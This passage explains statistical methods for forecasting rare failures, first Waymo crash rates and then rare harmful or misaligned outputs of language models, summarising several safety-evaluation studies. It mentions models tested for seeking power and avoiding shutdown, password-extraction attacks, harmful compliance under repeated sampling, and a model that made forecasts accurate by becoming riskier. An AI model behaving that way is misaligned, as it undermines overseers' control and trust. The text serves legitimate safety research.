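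This is Waymo's own analysis, but it uses reports that the regulator publishes, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. Its methods have passed peer review, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo would compare less favourably with sober, attentive ones. The analysis also leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven little.

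The figure for serious injuries is impressive but is based on three crashes. Waymo identifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the report in time, so the count could rise. Even if the count doubled to six, it would be about a tenth of the human figure.

### Too few miles for deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. The chance that they would cause none is 5.2%, so even a record without deaths would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance. The result depends on which year's rate the analyst uses. Testimony from RAND gives a slightly higher rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles for 2015. At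 that rate, 267 million miles without a death would be enough, and Waymo has already driven farther than that. If one death had occurred, the distance needed at Kalra and Paddock's rate would be about 435 million miles, and with two deaths it would be about 578 million.

The national death rate is a poor benchmark because it includes motorways and country roads, and Waymo advises against using it. A local rate for city streets would be fairer. The analyst would still have to put the two figures on the same basis, because a death rate counts people killed, while Waymo counts its vehicles that are in crashes.

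It would be surprising if Waymo's cars had far fewer serious injuries than human drivers but just as many deaths, because speeding and drunk driving cause many fatal crashes and Waymo's cars do neither. But inferring fewer deaths is still an extrapolation from less severe crashes, and Kalra and Paddock warned that automated cars might bring new dangers, such as cyberattacks. A fault or an attack could affect every car with the same software at once. The intervals in the table are calculated as if crashes were independent, so they do not account for the possibility of one fault causing dozens of crashes in a day.

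The software also changes over time. An example on Waymo's website gives 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in the first 71.1 million miles. If the company counted the later total of 80 in the same way, there were 46 in the next 200 million miles, and the rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles. In that case, the combined record understates the safety of the newer versions. No single version has driven anything close to the full 271 million miles, and a future version could be worse.

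None of the near-miss studies or simulations above predicted a crash rate for Waymo's cars, so we can't tell from this record whether their methods work. Waymo could test near-miss extrapolation with data it already has. It could fit a tail to the near misses from the first 71 million miles, predict the number of airbag crashes in the next 200 million, and compare the prediction with the 46 that apparently occurred. This would be a much harder test than the one in Leeds, because a count of 46 has a margin of error of roughly 30%. Passing it would support near-miss estimates of moderately severe crashes, but there would still be too few deaths to check estimates of fatal crashes.

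## Forecasting rare failures of language models

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, have the same problem as makers of automated cars, but on a larger scale. They test a model on thousands or perhaps millions of prompts (the questions and instructions that users type), and users then send it billions. Suppose one prompt in 100 million leads a model to give dangerous help that it should refuse to give. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of including no such prompt, but a deployment with ten billion prompts would include about 100.

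Testers of language models have the advantage that they can repeat the exact same prompt as often as they like. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt might produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore a risk score that measures how close a prompt came to causing a failure, even if the first answer was a refusal.

### Extending a line through the riskiest prompts

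Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast failures in deployment. Most of the authors worked at Anthropic, whose Claude models they tested. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw test prompts at random from the kind of prompts the model will receive in use.
2. For each prompt, find the probability p of a bad response, either by sampling many responses or by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to each next word.
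3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of prompts that score at least ψ: ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
5. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, find the point on the line where S is 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert it back to a probability, p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of a bad response and the tenth-riskiest has a one in a million chance. The values of −ln p are 9.2 and 13.8, so a tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln p by two thirds. Extending the line through these two points applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase, which gives a probability of 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000 and 6.5% for the riskiest in a million. If the riskiest test prompt had a probability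 of one in 1,000 instead, the forecast for the riskiest in a million would be 42%. Fitting the line to ten scores makes the forecast only slightly less sensitive to a single prompt.

The conversion in step 3 keeps every forecast between 0 and 1, so the method can't produce impossible values like those the liver model gave for ALT. The straight line in step 4 is equivalent to an exponential tail for ψ, with a shape parameter ξ of 0. Extreme value theory allows other shapes. Jones and colleagues justify this one by analogy with the steady improvement of language models during training, which supports the choice but doesn't prove it. Ten scores would be too few to estimate ξ well anyway, since the standard error would be about 0.3.

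### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models from 2024, and the base versions of both, on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability of a particular harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

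A second group of experiments tested for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in answers to multiple-choice questions. Here the 100,000 prompts were system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to turn a general model into, say, a medical or sales assistant.

The table gives the average forecast error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

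| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Normal distribution for all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: highest risk of any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous substances: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest risk of any system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above a risk of one half | 1.05 | 4.10 |

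The line through the highest scores was better in every row, as expected if ordinary prompts provide little information about the riskiest ones. Jones and colleagues call the forecasts high-quality, but that is too generous for the first row, where the error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error was still a factor of about 20.

A few forecasts were also much worse than the average. The researchers report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, though, so a large relative error often made little practical difference. The average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

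The third row concerns the chance that at least one of n prompts produces a harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when every prompt is nearly safe. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million risk of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. A developer who looked only for prompts that regularly produce harmful answers would miss this danger.

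Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact answer or keyword, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for the keyword. The forecasts were off by 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They were right 75% of the time about whether the highest risk would exceed one half.

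None of the forecasts extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extending the line by six. Jones and colleagues say their method could "seamlessly extrapolate" to such deployments, but a bend in the tail too slight to notice over three orders of magnitude could greatly change the forecast over six.

### Three sources of error

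Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed why these forecasts go wrong. They divided the error, meaning the forecast minus the highest score that actually occurs, into three main parts:

error ≈ T + C − G

The first part, T, is sampling noise. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor, so a developer can't remove it by choosing a better-behaved model. With ten scores and a deployment ten times the size of the test, T makes the forecast too high on average, by about a third of the true rise in the highest score between the two sizes. This bias arises because the method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts as a one-in-1,001 prompt. That prompt's true rarity varies from test to test and, on a logarithmic scale, is greater on average, so the fitted line climbs too steeply. A different rule for assigning rarities to the test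 scores can remove the bias, but not the random variation around it.

The second part, C, comes from the true scores curving away from the line. They level off below it if the tail is lighter than exponential, which makes the forecast too high, and rise above it if the tail is heavier, which makes the forecast too low.

The third part, G, is the most troubling because the test data may contain no sign of it. It arises when the deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. If a kind of prompt makes up a share ε of all prompts, the chance that it is absent from M test prompts but present among n deployment prompts is

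(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

Suppose that one user in 100,000 writes in a mixture of two languages that makes the model's safety training less reliable (an invented weakness). A test of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none from these users, while a deployment of a billion prompts would include about 10,000 from them. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the forecast could be far too low even if those scores lie on a perfect line.

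Better curve fitting can't solve this problem, because scores on common prompts may be no help in predicting scores on rare ones. Comparing the test prompts with real ones is not a reliable safeguard either. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two collections of prompts can have almost the same distribution of risk scores, by standard overall measures, while their extremes differ by any amount. For a deployment of a billion prompts, making two prompts in every billion extremely risky is enough to create such a difference.

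### Forecasts for real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 real English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The risk score was the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

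Forecasts made from 44 test prompts were too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the highest probability in deployment was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast. Among the Gemma models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

In one illustrated case, the forecast came from a line through the 50 highest scores in a test of 250 prompts. It gave the riskiest of 2,050 other prompts about a 0.05% chance of producing an offensive first word. The actual chance was 3.2%, so the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. Schwarzer and Niekum chose this case to show a large error, so it is not typical. The factors for the eleven models are also somewhat pessimistic, because each comes from the least favourable deployment size and 44 prompts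 is a very small test. But sampling noise usually pushes forecasts up, so typical forecasts that are too low suggest that the tails themselves are not straight.

The method's forecasts can be too low or too high. In another analysis of WildChat, the researchers again used the probability of an offensive first word, and each time forecast to ten times the size of the test. On average, the forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the method by adding a fixed safety margin, or assume that a larger test will make the forecast steadily more accurate.

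### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model could make such forecasts accurate by becoming riskier on the test prompts. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the forecast error fell, but the highest failure probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would directly raise a task's risk score.

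The researchers first tried this in two settings they had designed to make the usual forecast fail. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. In the other, an agent had to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords and 14 on new grids, so the typical errors became about 8 and 4 times smaller.

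In the password game, the new method did clearly better than training the model simply to keep the secret, which improved the forecast by a factor of less than 6. On the grids, ordinary training for better performance did as well as the new method, improving the forecast by a factor of 15. The new method did better there only after the researchers also corrected each forecast using the training data, with a factor of 52 against 26 for ordinary training.

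The gains on real prompts were smaller. On the toxic WildChat messages, a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by less than half. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. Earlier runs on these messages had appeared far more successful, but the trained models had collapsed and mostly replied with strings of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum disclose this and do not count those runs as evidence.

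A more basic limitation is that the training data must include the rare kinds of task, so the method can't make a model predictable on a kind of prompt that nobody has collected. It worked on new passwords and new grids, but the training data already included the same kinds of attacks and traps. A developer who already has such a large collection of prompts could measure the risk on it directly, so the method mainly helps those who need to make repeated forecasts from small tests.

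### Searching for failures instead of extrapolating

Importance sampling, which engineers use to make dangerous traffic situations more frequent in simulations, is another way to estimate rare failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared it with a form of extrapolation on three very small language models. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a model choose one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. The true probabilities, measured by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, in which ordinary sampling would probably not find even one example.

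The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that produced the token and corrected for how unusual those inputs were. The extrapolation methods fitted a distribution to numbers inside the model and calculated the probability from its tail. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally more accurate than extrapolation.

This result does not show that importance sampling would beat the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who extrapolated from risk scores rather than from a model's internal numbers. Wu and Hilton also knew the exact probability of every input because they generated the inputs from a formula, and nobody has such a formula for the messages real users will write.

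For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no example and returns an estimate of zero, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Wu and Hilton had handled zeros by adjusting the estimates using the true answers, which would not be available in practice. Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the chance of passing each of several rising levels and multiplies the results, so six steps of one in ten give one in a million. It was often the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, one of the older extrapolation methods could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer might sensibly prefer that bias when the harm is severe.

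A successful search produces actual failures, which developers can examine and fix. Extrapolation needs no failures, and Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe ones could itself be dangerous. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains that a search without the correction for unusual inputs reveals where and how a model fails but not how often users would encounter the failure.

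### Asking the same question again

Finding risky prompts has been the main concern so far, but a single prompt can also have rare bad answers, which a test that asks each question once will usually miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, and complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness. For the best of the five models, the rate rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

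An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and it must be extremely accurate for counts like these to be reliable. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of safe requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer. The 17.9% result suggests that false alarms were much rarer than this, at least for that model. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could alter a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a risk measured for one wording poorly predicts what users will experience.

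HealthBench, a medical benchmark published in 2025, takes repeated answers into account. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations and was developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the answers, and a typical conversation has 11, *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the overall score is the average over all conversations, weighted equally.

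The worst-of-k score is the score of the poorest of k answers to the same question. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that performance falls by a third when judged by the worst case, even though leading models had doubled their average scores within a year. The models remained unreliable at answering questions about emergencies and asking for missing information. These findings describe models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be more consistent.

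The size of such a fall depends heavily on k. Suppose the scores of a model's answers to a question are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The worst of 4 answers would average about 50, and the worst of 16 about 42. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only at the same k. Grading errors also make the fall larger, because the lowest of several scores partly reflects harsh grading.

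A worst-of-k score is useful for measuring how inconsistent a model's answers usually are, but it is unlikely to detect rare disasters. If one answer in 10,000 contains fatal advice, a sample of 16 answers will include such an answer only 0.16% of the time. The points system can also hide a serious omission, because an answer may earn most of its points for clear and accurate explanations while failing to tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. *ClinConsensus* reduces this problem slightly by giving no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10 of 30 criteria, but an answer could still pass without meeting the most important one.

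### Variation within and between questions

Two models can have the same average failure rate but need very different tests. Suppose model A always fails on 10% of questions and never on the others, while model B fails 10% of the time on every question. Both give bad answers to 10% of patients. But if testers ask each question 16 times, model A fails at least once on 10% of the questions and model B on 81%.

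*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates these two kinds of variation with a standard formula:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between answers to one question

All of model A's variance is between questions, and all of model B's is between answers. If a test has N questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions)/N + (variance between answers)/(N × K)

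Asking each question more often reduces only the second term. On a benchmark of programming tasks, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model. Even unlimited repetition would therefore reduce the standard error of the average by only 3% to 23%. The proportions may differ for medical questions, but testers who want a more precise average should usually add questions rather than repeat old ones.

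To forecast rare failures, testers need repeated answers to each question to estimate its risk, and many different questions to find out how that risk is distributed. A question with no bad answers in 100 attempts could still have a risk of up to 3%. Jones and colleagues fit their line to only the ten highest scores, so they suggest that testers can stop sampling answers to questions that are unlikely to score that high and concentrate on the rest.

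A developer could apply this to medical advice by choosing one clearly defined harm, such as failing to recommend emergency care, and estimating its probability for each question. HealthBench's conversations would be a questionable basis for the forecast, because language models generated most of them. Real patients may describe their symptoms in ways those models seldom do. If the most dangerous questions are phrased in those ways, the forecast will be too low, however many times the testers repeat the other questions. A random sample of real patients' questions, used with their consent, would be better, though even a large sample could miss the rarest kinds of question.
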